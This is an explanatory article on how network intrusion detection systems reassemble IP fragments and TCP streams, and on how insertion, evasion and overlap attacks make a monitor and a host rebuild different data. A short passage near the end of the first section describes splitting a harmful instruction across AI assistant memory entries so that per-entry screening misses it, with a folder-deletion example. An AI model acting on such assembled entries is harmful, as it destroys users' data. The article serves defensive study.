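# Fragmentation evasion and stream reassembly in network intrusion detection

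## How is network data split, and what does an intrusion detection system see?

A network intrusion detection system ("the monitor") is a program or appliance that reads copies of the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when it recognises an attack. The machine that receives the traffic, and that the monitor protects, is "the host". Networks carry data in small pieces, and an attacker can spread an attack over several of them so that no single piece is recognisable as an attack. A monitor that inspects the pieces one at a time then raises no alert, while the host puts them back together and receives the whole attack. The usual solution is reassembly, in which the monitor also puts the pieces back in order and searches the result.

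Networks split data into pieces, and it is hard for a monitor to reassemble them exactly as the host does. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described ways to make a monitor and a host end up with different data, and all four of the popular products they tested were vulnerable. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, found that three widely deployed monitors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, still did not always rebuild data as hosts do.

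### Packets and fragments

The Internet Protocol (IP) moves data in packets. A packet is a block of data preceded by a header, typically 20 bytes long, which contains the sender's and receiver's addresses and a few other fields needed for delivery. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) defines version 4 (IPv4), which networks still use. IPv4 treats each packet independently and does not guarantee that packets will arrive, or that they will arrive in the order they were sent.

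Each link on a network path has a maximum transmission unit (MTU), the largest packet it can carry. On ordinary Ethernet this is 1,500 bytes. A sender knows the MTU of its own first link but not those of later links, and the smallest MTU on the path sets the limit for the whole path. This limit can also change without notice, because a path can change when a link or router fails, according to *IP Fragmentation Considered Fragile*, a 2020 guidance document by Bonica, Baker and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet standards.

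A router (a machine that passes packets from one link to the next) sometimes receives a packet too large for the next link. If the sender has set the Don't Fragment flag in the header, the router discards the packet. Otherwise, it splits the data into fragments and sends each one as a packet with its own header. The receiving host uses three header fields to reassemble the data. The identification number is the same in every fragment of a packet. The offset is the position in the original data where the fragment begins, counted in blocks of 8 bytes. The More Fragments flag is 1 on every fragment except the last, where it is 0.

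A 4,000-byte packet with a 20-byte header carries 3,980 bytes of data. If the packet must cross a link with an MTU of 1,500 bytes, each fragment needs its own 20-byte header, which leaves room for 1,480 bytes of data. Postel's procedure divides this room into 8-byte blocks and drops any remainder. Here, (1,500 − 20) / 8 is exactly 185 blocks, so the first fragment carries 185 × 8 = 1,480 bytes. The second carries the same amount and begins at block 185. The third begins at block 370 and carries the remaining 3,980 − 2,960 = 1,020 bytes.

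| Fragment | Data carried | Offset field | Byte positions in the original data | More Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,480 bytes | 0 | 0 to 1,479 | 1 |
| Second | 1,480 bytes | 185 | 1,480 to 2,959 | 1 |
| Third | 1,020 bytes | 370 | 2,960 to 3,979 | 0 |

The offset field counts in blocks of 8 bytes because it has only 13 bits. It can hold 8,192 different values, while a packet can be up to 65,535 bytes long. Counting in eights covers the whole length, but requires every fragment except the last to carry a multiple of 8 bytes.

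A router further along can split a fragment again. If the second fragment in the table reached a link with an MTU of 576 bytes, each new piece could hold 69 blocks, or 552 bytes, and the router would send three pieces of 552, 552 and 376 bytes at offsets 185, 254 and 323. All three would have the More Fragments flag set to 1, since the fragment they came from was not the end of the packet. Offsets always refer to the original data, so the receiving host does not need to track how many routers split the packet. It collects the fragments that share a source, a destination, a protocol and an identification number, and places each one at its offset.

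A packet usually carries a second header just after the IP header, with port numbers that tell the host which program the data is for. When the packet is split, that second header normally travels only in the first fragment. Bonica and colleagues describe the problem this causes for a simple firewall, a device that admits or blocks traffic by rules, if those rules depend on port numbers and the firewall keeps no record of earlier packets. The firewall cannot tell where the later fragments belong, so it must either admit them all, including some attacks, or block them all, including legitimate traffic.

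### Segments and the byte stream

Most programs that need reliable delivery use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on top of IP and adds the reliability that IP lacks. Eddy's 2022 version of the standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, describes the service as a reliable, in-order stream of bytes. The sending program writes bytes to the stream, TCP cuts the stream into segments and sends each segment inside an IP packet, and the receiving program reads the same bytes.

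TCP gives every byte in the stream a sequence number. The two machines exchange starting numbers when they open the connection, and each segment's header gives the number of its first byte. Suppose a program sends HELLOWORLD, and the H has number 1001. TCP might send HELL with the number 1001, OWOR with 1005 and LD with 1009.

The host answers with acknowledgements. An acknowledgement of 1005 means that every byte before 1005 has arrived and that the host expects byte 1005 next. If the network loses OWOR, the host still acknowledges 1005 when LD arrives. Because the acknowledgement number does not advance, the sender eventually transmits OWOR again. Once OWOR arrives, a host that has kept LD can acknowledge 1011 and pass all ten letters to the program.

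Two features of this arrangement matter a good deal for detection. First, TCP does not guarantee that segment boundaries will match the units in which the program wrote its data, so a word, command or file name can be split across two segments even in innocent traffic. Second, retransmission can deliver the same byte positions twice, which is called an overlap, and the two copies may contain different data.

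Fragmentation and segmentation can also occur together, since a router may fragment a packet that carries one segment of a longer stream. Aubard and colleagues call both "chunking", and the receiver does much the same job in each case. It waits for the pieces, orders them by number and joins them. The two differ in scale, because a fragment belongs to one packet, which has a maximum length, whereas a TCP stream can run for as long as the connection stays open.

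TCP is designed to avoid IP fragmentation. On a link with a 1,500-byte MTU, a segment can carry 1,460 bytes of the stream after 20 bytes each for the IP and TCP headers. To learn what fits on the rest of the path, the sender can set the Don't Fragment flag. A router that has to discard an oversized packet then sends back an error message with the MTU of the link that was too small. In IP version 6, routers may not fragment packets; only the original sender can. Bonica and colleagues advise software designers to rely on fragments as little as possible, partly because many networks discard them. In one measurement they report, at least 28% of the sampled paths failed to carry IPv6 fragments. They don't recommend abandoning fragmentation, since some applications still need it. A monitor therefore has to examine fragments without treating every one as a sign of an attack.

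### What the monitor reads

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) describes how organisations install monitors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the guide and retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it, so some of the product detail is old, but the basic layout has not changed. Each sensor has a network card that accepts every packet passing by, whatever its destination. Sensors usually sit at a boundary, such as where an organisation's network meets the internet. Large installations have hundreds of them.

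Packets can reach a sensor by several routes. Many network switches have a spanning port that copies the traffic going through the switch. It costs little, but a busy switch may fail to copy some packets. A network tap connects directly to the cable and copies everything on it, but it requires extra equipment and usually a short outage during installation.

The monitor sees the packets that cross one point in the network, but not how the host handles them. In an example from Ptacek and Newsham, a host that has run out of memory discards packets that the monitor has already counted as delivered. They describe the monitor's work as prediction, because it has to infer from the packets how another machine will behave.

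Many monitors recognise attacks by their signatures, which are patterns of bytes or events that identify known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham give the example of "phf", the name of a web-server program that attackers exploited in the 1990s. The monitor searches the traffic for those three letters and raises an alert when it finds them in a request such as "GET /cgi-bin/phf?". This method is fast and good at finding known attacks, but it can miss one that has been changed slightly. Scarfone and Mell mention a signature for a malicious attachment named "freepics.exe", which an attacker can defeat by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". For this reason, most products add other methods, such as comparing current traffic with a profile of normal activity.

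Splitting an attack across packets changes how its bytes travel but not the bytes themselves, unlike renaming a file, which changes the attack itself. Whether the monitor detects a split attack therefore depends on whether it searches each packet as it passes or the stream that the host will eventually read.

### A copy of the traffic, or a device in its path

The monitors described so far are passive. They inspect a copy of the traffic, and the original packets reach the host whether or not the monitor has finished with them. A passive monitor therefore doesn't slow traffic, but it has little power to stop an attack. Some try to break off a suspicious TCP connection by sending both ends a forged request to close it, but Scarfone and Mell note that the request often arrives too late.

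The alternative is to put the device in the path, so that traffic must pass through it to reach the host. The device can then drop or alter a packet before the host receives it. Vendors tend to call such a device an intrusion prevention system, though the same software, such as the open-source Suricata, can often run either passively or in the path. *IPS Concept*, a chapter of Suricata's manual, says that the passive mode inspects TCP data only after the host has acknowledged it. The acknowledgement is some evidence that the host accepted the data. In the path, Suricata must inspect data before the host receives it, so it inspects new data at once, together with earlier data from the same stream where it can.

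What happens when an intrusion detection system fails also depends on its placement. A system fails open if traffic continues unchecked, and fails closed if traffic stops. Ptacek and Newsham took these terms from firewalls, where good practice was to fail closed so that a crashed firewall let nobody in. A passive monitor can only fail open, because the traffic does not pass through it. An attacker who can crash it or exhaust its resources may then proceed unobserved.

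An in-path device can fail open or closed, and the choice applies to much more than crashes. Suricata's *Exception Policies* apply when the software reaches a memory limit, meets an error in an application's protocol or encounters a TCP connection that is already under way. In the path, Suricata by default fails closed for most of these conditions and drops the affected traffic; in passive mode it ignores them. Scarfone and Mell are more permissive about overload. They recommend in-path devices that can recognise a heavy load and then either drop low-priority traffic or fail open by passing certain kinds with little or no analysis, because a device that loses packets or delays them too long disrupts the network it protects. Failing closed also creates a security risk, because an attacker who can trigger the failure can cut off legitimate users.

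### The same question in an assistant's memory

Some AI assistants have a memory, a store of text or records kept from one session and retrieved in later ones. To keep out harmful entries, a developer may check each one alone before the assistant stores it, which is called per-entry screening here. However, the assistant may retrieve several entries and act on them together. For example, one entry might give a folder a nickname, and a later one might be an instruction to clear out whatever has that nickname every Friday. Each looks harmless on its own, but an assistant that follows both will delete the folder's contents. Scarfone and Mell describe a close parallel in networks that divide traffic among several sensors. If two sensors each receive one step of an attack, and each step is benign on its own, the attack may go unrecognised. In both settings, the pieces are checked separately but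 the recipient uses them together, which raises the question of whether network engineers' remedies for packets would also work for stored sentences.

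## Why does checking each packet miss a split attack, and how does reassembly catch it?

Suppose a monitor looks for the signature "phf", and an attacker sends the request "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" to a web server in two TCP segments. One has sequence number 1000 and carries "GET /cgi-bin/p", which fills bytes 1000 to 1013, and the other has sequence number 1014 and carries "hf?". If the monitor searches each packet separately, it doesn't find "phf" in either, so it raises no alert. But the receiving host joins the segments at byte 1014, so the web server reads the whole request.

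Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Techniques*, call this packet splitting and use the term only for pieces that do not overlap. In their example, a signature looks for "/bin/sh", the path of the Unix command interpreter, and an attacker splits that string into "/bin" and "/sh" so neither piece matches the signature. The attacker doesn't have to forge or damage anything, because TCP lets a sender split its stream anywhere. Paxson (1998), in *Bro*, an account of the monitor now called Zeek, notes that accidental splits have the same effect, so a monitor that checks each packet separately will miss some attacks that nobody tried to hide.

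A sender can also split the request with IP fragments, but less finely, because a fragment can begin only at a multiple of 8 bytes. If the request travels in one segment with a 20-byte TCP header, it starts at byte 20 of the packet's data, and "phf" fills bytes 33 to 35. A fragment can begin at byte 32 or byte 40 but not in between, so "phf" happens to stay whole. Any signature of nine bytes or more can be split, because it always contains a point where a new fragment could begin.

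### Tiny fragments and fragments out of order

Very small fragments can split a header as well as the text after it. *Security Considerations for IP Fragment Filtering* (Ziemba, Reed and Traina, 1995) describes such an attack on packet filters, the rules by which a router admits or blocks packets. A filter meant to stop outsiders from opening connections examines two flags in the TCP header, because a request to open a connection has the SYN flag set to 1 and the ACK flag set to 0. Both flags are in the fourteenth byte of the header. The attacker puts only 8 bytes of data, the minimum, in the first fragment, which leaves room for the port numbers and the sequence number but not for the flags. The filter has no flags to test in the first fragment and typically doesn't look for them in the second, so it lets both through, and the host reassembles them into a request to open a connection.

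Ziemba and colleagues proposed a remedy that works without reassembly, in which a router discards every TCP fragment whose offset field contains 1. The second fragment in this attack starts at byte 8, so it has that offset, and without it the host can never complete the packet. Ziemba and colleagues argue that no legitimate sender should produce such a fragment, since that would take a link with the smallest MTU that IP permits, 68 bytes, and an IP header of the maximum length, 60 bytes. The rule works because the filter needs only a few fields at a fixed place near the start of the packet. A signature such as "phf" can appear anywhere in a stream, so no similar rule can keep it in one piece.

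Sending fragments out of order can also defeat a filter that judges the first fragment of a packet and applies that decision to the rest, a method that Ziemba and colleagues take from a 1989 report by Mogul. If a later fragment arrives before the first one, the filter has no decision to apply and may let the fragment through. Ptacek and Newsham warned of similar mistakes in monitors. Because fragments usually arrive in order, a programmer can easily assume that they always will, and an attacker can then escape detection by scrambling them. A programmer can also mistakenly have the monitor reassemble a packet as soon as the fragment marked as the last one arrives, although earlier fragments may still be on their way.

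### Why arrival order is not enough

A detector can catch a split signature with little extra work by remembering some earlier text and searching it together with the new packet. Paxson mentions systems that did this, perhaps keeping the text from the beginning of the current line. This method catches the "phf" request split across two segments if both arrive in order. If a packet is late or missing, however, the remembered text has a gap that can hide part of the signature.

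Ptacek and Newsham discuss some systems that ignored sequence numbers and appended data in the order it arrived, and conclude, "These systems do not work." Segments arrive out of order even in normal traffic, for example when the network switches to a faster route and later segments overtake earlier ones. If "hf?" overtakes "GET /cgi-bin/p", a system that follows arrival order searches "hf?GET /cgi-bin/p" and finds no match.

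Retransmission causes errors too. Suppose the letters "p", "h" and "f" travel in separate segments, and the sender transmits the "h" twice because the acknowledgement was late. The host drops the second copy and reads "phf", but the system reads "phhf" and misses the attack. The system can also report an attack that never took place if an innocent stream contains "hf" followed by "p" and the network swaps the two.

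The host avoids these errors by using the offsets and sequence numbers that come with the data. A monitor receives the same numbers and can use them the same way.

### Rebuilding an IP packet

The monitor has to reassemble fragments before it can process TCP, because the TCP header itself may be split across fragments. An attacker can count on the host to reassemble them too, because the rules for internet hosts, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Reassembly*, require every host to reassemble packets of up to at least 576 bytes.

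The monitor keeps a queue of fragments for each unfinished packet and matches them by the same header fields the host uses. Knowing when a packet is complete is harder, because no header field gives the number of fragments. Clark (1982) solved this in *IP datagram reassembly algorithms* by listing what is missing instead of what has arrived. ("Datagram" is another word for packet.) The algorithm records each missing stretch, or "hole", by the numbers of its first and last bytes. At the start there is one hole, from 0 to infinity, because the receiver does not yet know how long the packet is.

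When a fragment arrives, the algorithm compares it with each hole on the list. If the two don't touch, the hole stays as it was. If they do, the algorithm deletes the hole and adds back whatever the fragment has left unfilled:

- If the fragment starts after the hole's first byte, there is a smaller hole in front of it.
- If the fragment ends before the hole's last byte and its More Fragments flag is 1, there is a smaller hole behind it. If the flag is 0, the packet ends with this fragment, so nothing behind it is missing.

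The packet is complete when the list is empty. The table uses the 4,000-byte packet from the previous section, which carried 3,980 bytes of data in three fragments. In this example, the last fragment arrives first.

| Fragment that arrives | Bytes it fills | More Fragments | Holes before | Holes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2,960 to 3,979 | 0 | 0 to infinity | 0 to 2,959 |
| First | 0 to 1,479 | 1 | 0 to 2,959 | 1,480 to 2,959 |
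| Second | 1,480 to 2,959 | 1 | 1,480 to 2,959 | none |

A monitor that started reassembling as soon as it saw a More Fragments flag of 0 would have had only 1,020 of the 3,980 bytes. The hole that reaches to infinity prevents a different error. If only the first two fragments had arrived, there would have been no gap between the bytes received, and the packet might have looked complete, but the list would still have contained a hole from 2,960 to infinity. The list becomes empty only when the last fragment and everything before it have arrived.

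Clark kept the bookkeeping small by storing each hole's two numbers inside the hole itself, in buffer space still waiting for data. In a test version, the code for managing the holes took about 20 lines. The unfinished packets take up far more memory than the list of holes, and a monitor has to store them for every host it protects.

Once the monitor has rebuilt the packet, tiny fragments no longer hide anything, because the TCP header is whole again and its flags are in their usual place.

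### Rebuilding a TCP stream

A TCP stream can last for hours, so the monitor has to search it as the bytes arrive. To do this, it keeps a record for each connection, which Ptacek and Newsham call a TCP control block. The record identifies the connection by the client's and server's addresses and port numbers. It also holds the monitor's place in both the stream sent by the client and the stream sent by the server.

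The monitor normally gets each stream's starting point from the three packets that open a connection. The client sends a request with its starting sequence number, the server replies with an acknowledgement and its own starting number, and the client acknowledges the reply. The opening request uses one sequence number, so a client that starts at 999 numbers its first byte of text 1000.

A monitor that starts up while a connection is under way has missed this exchange. It can ignore the connection or take its starting point from the first data it sees. Ptacek and Newsham consider both choices risky, because ignoring the connection means missing everything in it, while trusting the first data lets an attacker throw off the count by sending forged data with a false number.

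After that, the monitor compares the number of each new segment with the number of the next byte it needs. There are three possibilities:

- If the numbers are equal, the monitor adds the segment to the stream and checks whether any segment it has been holding now fits.
- If the segment's number is higher, something before it is missing, and the monitor holds the segment until the gap closes.
- If the segment's number is lower, at least part of the segment repeats earlier bytes. When the copies agree, the monitor can ignore the repeated part.

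Suppose the two segments of the "phf" request arrive in the wrong order. The monitor needs byte 1000 but receives "hf?", which begins at byte 1014, so it holds these three bytes without searching them. Then "GET /cgi-bin/p" arrives with sequence number 1000 and fills bytes 1000 to 1013. The monitor already has byte 1014, so it joins the two pieces, releases all 17 bytes of "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" for searching, and waits for byte 1017.

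Hosts do much the same, though Eddy's version of the standard only recommends that they keep segments that arrive early. A host that discards them has to wait for the sender to resend them. The monitor may then have the text before the host does, but both receive the same text as long as the sender repeats it exactly.

### Searching across a boundary

Even after putting the segments in order, the monitor can still miss "phf" if it starts a new search each time it releases data. When the segments arrive in order, it can release "GET /cgi-bin/p" at once and "hf?" a moment later, so neither release contains the whole string.

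A finite automaton lets the monitor avoid searching the whole connection again every time new text arrives, which would be very slow. It is a simple procedure that reads one character at a time and stores only its current position. For "phf", the position is a number from 0 to 3 that shows how much of the signature the most recent characters match. A "p" always moves the automaton to position 1, because a new match may be starting there. An "h" moves it from 1 to 2, and an "f" moves it from 2 to 3, which triggers an alert. In every other case, it returns to 0.

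| Bytes | Text | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1012 | GET /cgi-bin/ | 0 | 0 |
| 1013 | p | 0 | 1 |
| 1014 | h | 1 | 2 |
| 1015 | f | 2 | 3 (alert) |

The segment boundary falls between bytes 1013 and 1014. The monitor stores the number 1 in the connection record there and resumes from 1 when the next segment arrives. If it restarted at 0, the "h" and the "f" would leave it at 0, and it would raise no alert.

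Monitors look for many signatures, and searching for each one separately would take too long. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, combines a list of fixed strings into one automaton that finds them all in a single pass. When a partial match fails, the automaton moves to the position for the longest ending of the text so far that could still begin a match. In "/bin/bin/sh", for example, a search for "/bin/sh" gets as far as "/bin/" and then meets a "b" where it needs an "s". The automaton moves back to the position for "/b", since those two characters may start a match, and then finds "/bin/sh". The current position is still a single number, so the monitor can carry it from one segment to the next, as it does for "phf".

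Paxson's 1999 version of *Bro* describes a pattern matcher meant to take new pieces of text as they arrive, without first copying the whole string, and to check a set of patterns with one automaton. At the time, the matching library was ready, but Bro's script interpreter still needed changes to use these features.

An automaton alone cannot replace reassembly, because it has to read the bytes in the right order. If it reads "hf?" before "GET /cgi-bin/p", it ends at position 1 and raises no alert. Cheng and colleagues mention a few attempts to avoid the overhead of reassembly by breaking signatures into short strings and searching individual segments for them. They note that these methods handle splitting but not other kinds of evasion.

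### Why the monitor cannot ask for a lost packet

TCP resends packets that the receiving host does not acknowledge, so it does not repair losses that affect only a passive monitor. If a busy switch fails to copy a packet to the monitor, or the monitor is too slow to read it, the host still receives and acknowledges the original, and the sender does not resend it. This leaves a permanent gap in the monitor's copy of the stream, and the monitor will miss a signature that crosses the gap.

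The effect of a lost packet therefore depends on where it is lost. If it is lost before it reaches the monitor's part of the network, both the monitor and the host miss it, and both receive the retransmission. If it is lost between the monitor and the host, the monitor receives the same bytes twice, which is harmless if the copies match. The loss does lasting damage only when the monitor misses a packet that the host receives.

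Ptacek and Newsham observe that the monitor can't easily tell at first whether a missing segment is late or lost. The host's acknowledgements usually show which. If the monitor is missing bytes 1000 to 1013 and the host acknowledges 1017, the host must already have them, and the monitor can expect no retransmission. This evidence isn't perfect, since Paxson saw faulty TCP software that sometimes acknowledged data nobody had sent.

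If the monitor misses enough packets, it may lose track of the sequence numbers and be unable to read the rest of the connection. Paxson therefore required that Bro not drop packets, even on a link carrying up to 100 megabits per second. Paxson thought it unsafe to assume that a burst of traffic was unlikely to coincide with an attack, because an attacker could cause the burst.

### How Bro used reassembled streams

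According to the Zeek project's history, Vern Paxson began work on Bro in 1995 at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which put it into operation in 1996. Bro monitored the laboratory's internet link. According to the 1998 account, the laboratory made about 600,000 connections and transferred 20 gigabytes of data on a typical day.

Bro worked in layers, and each layer passed on less data than it received. At the bottom, a filter kept the packets that opened and closed each TCP connection, which were enough to show who had communicated, for how long and how much data they had sent. It kept the full contents only for services that Bro could interpret. An "event engine" then checked the packets for errors, found the record for each connection, rebuilt the streams and turned them into events, such as a request for information about a particular user. At the top, scripts that the laboratory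 had written to express its security policy determined the response to each event.

Paxson illustrates the design with Finger, an old service that gives information about a machine's users. A client sends a single line with a user's name. Bro collected the line from the reassembled stream and passed the name to a script, which compared it with a list of sensitive accounts such as "root", the administrator's account on Unix machines. If a client sent "ro" in one segment and "ot" in the next, the script still received "root", so whoever wrote the script did not have to think about packets.

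Reassembly helps only with traffic that the monitor then examines. In 1998, Bro interpreted only four services, which did not include the web. Its filter discarded the contents of web connections, which made up 75 to 80% of all connections at the laboratory, so it would have missed the "phf" request whether split or whole.

The 1998 account describes how Bro rebuilt TCP streams but not how it handled IP fragments. In the 1999 version, Paxson adds a step in which Bro reassembles fragments before it looks up the connection, and reports that Bro, running on a working network, was detecting more and more attempts to use fragments to evade monitors.

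Bro could not keep every byte until a connection closed, because some connections carried enormous amounts of data. But if it discarded text soon after searching it, it could not detect a retransmission with different contents. Paxson solved this by assuming that an attacker controls at most one end of a connection. If the attacker controls the receiving end, the incoming data comes from a machine that can be trusted, so Bro can discard it after the search. If the attacker controls the sending end, Bro can trust the receiving machine's acknowledgements, provided that the network blocks forged packets. For example, once that machine has acknowledged everything up to byte 1017, it will not accept a new version of those bytes, so Bro no longer needs them. Paxson thought the assumption sacrificed very little, since an attacker who controlled both ends could hide messages in ways extremely hard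 to detect anyway.

### What reassembly guarantees

Each byte in the stream has a numbered position. If overlapping pieces have the same value at every position they share, the reassembled text is the same regardless of the order in which the pieces arrive or where the sender cut them. A monitor that has the same pieces as the host, and continues a partial match from one piece to the next, will therefore find "phf" in the reassembled text however the attacker has divided it.

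This guarantee holds only if the monitor receives every piece the host accepts and rejects every piece the host rejects. Partly for this reason, Bro verified each segment's checksum, a number used to detect data changed in transit. Damaged packets are common enough in legitimate traffic that a monitor without this check would sometimes include text the host had discarded. The monitor must also start from the right sequence number and keep segments that arrive early for as long as the host does.

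Reassembly can be harder on a network with several internet connections. The two directions of a conversation may take different routes, so that one monitor sees only what the client sends and another only what the server sends. Each monitor may then never see the acknowledgements Bro uses to determine when it can safely discard data. Paxson notes that an attacker who discovers this setup can exploit it, unless the monitors share their information about each connection.

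Even a perfect copy of the bytes does not always show how the receiving program will interpret them. In Telnet, a service for logging in to a machine remotely, a user can type "rb", delete the "b" and finish with "oot". The stream then contains the "b" and a delete character, but the login program receives "root". Different systems used different delete characters, so Bro tried more than one interpretation and checked each result.

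In practice, monitors did not always reassemble everything they should have. Cheng and colleagues tested three recent systems and concluded in 2012 that packet splitting could still be effective, although overlapping pieces had become less so. They give limited resources as the likely cause. A monitor on a large network may not have enough buffer space for every connection, and an attack can get through in the pieces it leaves unassembled. Packet splitting, as they define it, involves no overlap, so those pieces had only one correct order, and their headers contained the numbers needed to find it.

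## How can the monitor and the receiving machine rebuild different data?

The monitor and the host rebuild the same data only if they use the same pieces and resolve conflicts between those pieces in the same way. An attacker can exploit this by sending a piece that only one of the machines accepts, or two pieces that cover the same byte positions but contain different data. The monitor may then search harmless text while the host receives an attack.

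Ptacek and Newsham argue that a passive monitor cannot be sure it rebuilds the same data as the receiving machine, because the packets alone do not contain enough information. For example, most systems reject a packet with a bad checksum but some older ones may accept it, and nothing in the packet shows which kind of system will receive it. They call a case ambiguous if the monitor cannot reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They list nine ambiguities in IP and TCP, without claiming that the list is complete. Resolving each one requires knowledge of the network's layout, the host's settings or its operating system.

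### Insertion and evasion

In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts data that the host rejects. For example, an attacker might send "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" one character at a time, with the "p" at byte 1013. Before sending the "h", the attacker sends an "X" labeled as byte 1014 in a packet that the monitor accepts and the host rejects. When the "h" arrives, the monitor already has data for byte 1014 and discards the "h" as a repeat. The monitor therefore reconstructs "pXf" and raises no alert, while the host receives "phf".

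In an evasion attack, the host accepts data that the monitor rejects. Many writers also use "evasion" more loosely, for any way of escaping detection. In Ptacek and Newsham's example, the monitor wrongly discards several packets of the same request and is left with "GET /gin/f", which matches no signature. Insertion was the most common weakness in the products they tested, but they considered evasion easier to exploit and more damaging, because an attacker can send a whole connection in packets that the monitor rejects.

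Insertion works when the monitor is less strict than the host. Making the monitor stricter can prevent this, but it allows evasion whenever the monitor rejects a packet that the host accepts. Timeouts for incomplete packets involve a similar tradeoff. If some fragments of a packet never arrive, the host eventually discards the others, after a time that depends on its operating system. If the monitor waits longer than the host, it may use fragments that the host has already discarded, which is insertion. If it gives up sooner, the host may complete a packet that the monitor has abandoned, which is evasion.

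The monitor and the receiving host may also rebuild different data when the SYN packet that opens a TCP connection contains data. The TCP standard requires hosts to accept this data, but some may not handle it correctly. A monitor that ignores it will miss an attack on a host that follows the standard, but reading it may add data that a faulty host never accepted, so no single setting is right for both hosts. Stricter checking clearly helps only where nearly all hosts behave alike, as they do in rejecting bad checksums.

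### The tests of 1998

Ptacek and Newsham tested three commercial intrusion detection systems (RealSecure, NetRanger and SessionWall-3) and NFR, a programmable monitoring engine on which users could build their own. The test network was a quiet Ethernet with three machines: the monitor, a target host running the FreeBSD 2.2 operating system, and a machine that sent the packets. NetRanger needed its own expensive hardware, so they tested it over the internet at an organisation that already had a NetRanger system, and could not run every test on it.

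Each of the 27 tests used a different arrangement of packets that could look like the "phf" request. A program on the target host printed whatever text it received, which showed whether the attack had arrived. The monitor should have raised an alert when it had, but not when the host had rejected the packets. When a monitor failed to report an attack, the testers restarted it, repeated the test several times and checked that it could still detect the ordinary request.

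All four products detected the request both when it arrived in a single segment and when it arrived as one-character segments in order. Seven other tests split the request into IP fragments, some of them out of order, repeated or overlapping. No product detected the attack in any of these tests, although the testers could run only six of the seven on NetRanger. A separate test confirmed that NFR could reassemble a fragmented packet, but NFR could not find a signature in a TCP stream that arrived in fragments. Ptacek (2003) recalled in *tcp overlap*, a mailing-list message, that almost no intrusion detection system of the time tried to reassemble fragments.

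The table compares these results with three of the other tests.

| Product | Found "phf" in fragmented packets | Rejected bad IP checksums | Rejected bad TCP checksums | Found "phf" in the opening request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | No | No | No | Yes |
| NetRanger | No | Yes | No | No |
| SessionWall-3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NFR | No | No | No | Yes |

The last three columns show the tradeoff between insertion and evasion in real products. SessionWall-3 was the strictest of the four and rejected the damaged packets, but it missed the text in the opening request. RealSecure and NFR found that text but also accepted the damaged packets. SessionWall-3 was still vulnerable to insertion. When the testers sent extra opening requests partway through a connection, the host ignored them, but SessionWall-3 lost its place in the stream.

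Ptacek and Newsham warn against treating the number of failed tests as a score, because a single defect could make a product fail a whole group of them. They still conclude that a skilled attacker could completely evade every product they examined.

The failures with fragments were the most serious, but they are weak evidence for the claim that packets contain too little information. In most of those tests, the fragments contained everything needed to rebuild the request, but the products didn't reassemble them.

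### Which disagreements can better software fix?

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, separate this kind of failure from harder ones. They identify three reasons why a monitor and a host may disagree:

- **Incomplete analysis.** The monitor does not handle everything the protocol allows. It may not reassemble fragments, for example, or may reassemble them only when they arrive in order.
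- **Different host implementations.** The standards do not fully specify what to do in rare cases, so two hosts can interpret the same packets differently.
- **Unknown network layout.** The monitor does not know whether a packet that it has received will also reach the host.

Better software alone can, in principle, fix incomplete analysis, since the published standards contain the missing rules. The other two problems would remain, because the monitor needs facts about the host or the network that it cannot get from the traffic it is analysing. An attacker may be able to discover those facts by sending the host test packets and observing its replies, sometimes in ways that are very hard to detect.

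### Two versions of the same bytes

Aubard and colleagues use the strings "ATTACK" and "AT00CK" to show how hosts can interpret the same pieces differently. Suppose "00CK" arrives first, starting at byte 1002, and "ATTA" arrives next, starting at byte 1000. Both pieces contain data for bytes 1002 and 1003.

| Byte | 1000 | 1001 | 1002 | 1003 | 1004 | 1005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece that arrives first | | | 0 | 0 | C | K |
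| Piece that arrives second | A | T | T | A | | |
| Result if old data wins | A | T | 0 | 0 | C | K |
| Result if new data wins | A | T | T | A | C | K |

Sequence numbers give the position of each piece but don't determine which one to use. The sender transmitted both versions, so neither result is the "original" text. The result depends on the host's reassembly policy, its rule for which data to keep when pieces overlap.

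If the monitor keeps the old data and the host keeps the new data, the monitor reads "AT00CK" and misses the attack. If the policies are reversed, the monitor reports an attack that never reached the host, which wastes an analyst's time. Aubard and colleagues point out that the 1998 definitions of evasion and insertion do not quite fit this case, because they treat each packet as either wholly accepted or wholly rejected. Here, each machine accepts all of one piece and part of the other. Aubard and colleagues therefore call it evasion if the attack appears only in the host's data, and insertion if it appears only in the monitor's.

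Ptacek and Newsham found that hosts' policies could depend on the position of the pieces as well as their order of arrival. In a "forward overlap", the new piece starts before the old one and runs into it, as "ATTA" does above. In a "reverse overlap", the new piece starts partway through the old one, and they expected the old data to win on every system. For forward overlaps, they found these differences:

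| Operating system | Winner in overlapping IP fragments | Winner in overlapping TCP segments |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | Old data | Old data |
| Solaris 2.6 | Old data | New data |
| 4.4BSD (fragments) and FreeBSD 2.2 (segments) | New data | New data |
| Linux | New data | New data |
| HP-UX 9.01 | New data | New data |
| Irix 5.3 | New data | New data |
| AIX 3.25 | Not listed | New data |

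If the two pieces above were TCP segments, FreeBSD would rebuild them as "ATTACK" and Windows NT would rebuild them as "AT00CK". Solaris followed one policy for segments and the other for fragments, so a monitor that knows the receiving machine's operating system still needs separate rules for IP and TCP. In the tests, SessionWall-3 and NFR both resolved overlapping TCP segments differently from the FreeBSD host.

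These differences had little to do with security. In *overlapping TCP segments during reassembly*, a 2003 exchange on an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, one participant explained that the BSD code could cut data from the front of a stored segment more easily than from its end. When two segments overlap, the overlap is at the front of the one that starts later, so BSD trims that one. It therefore keeps the new data in a forward overlap and the old data in a reverse overlap.

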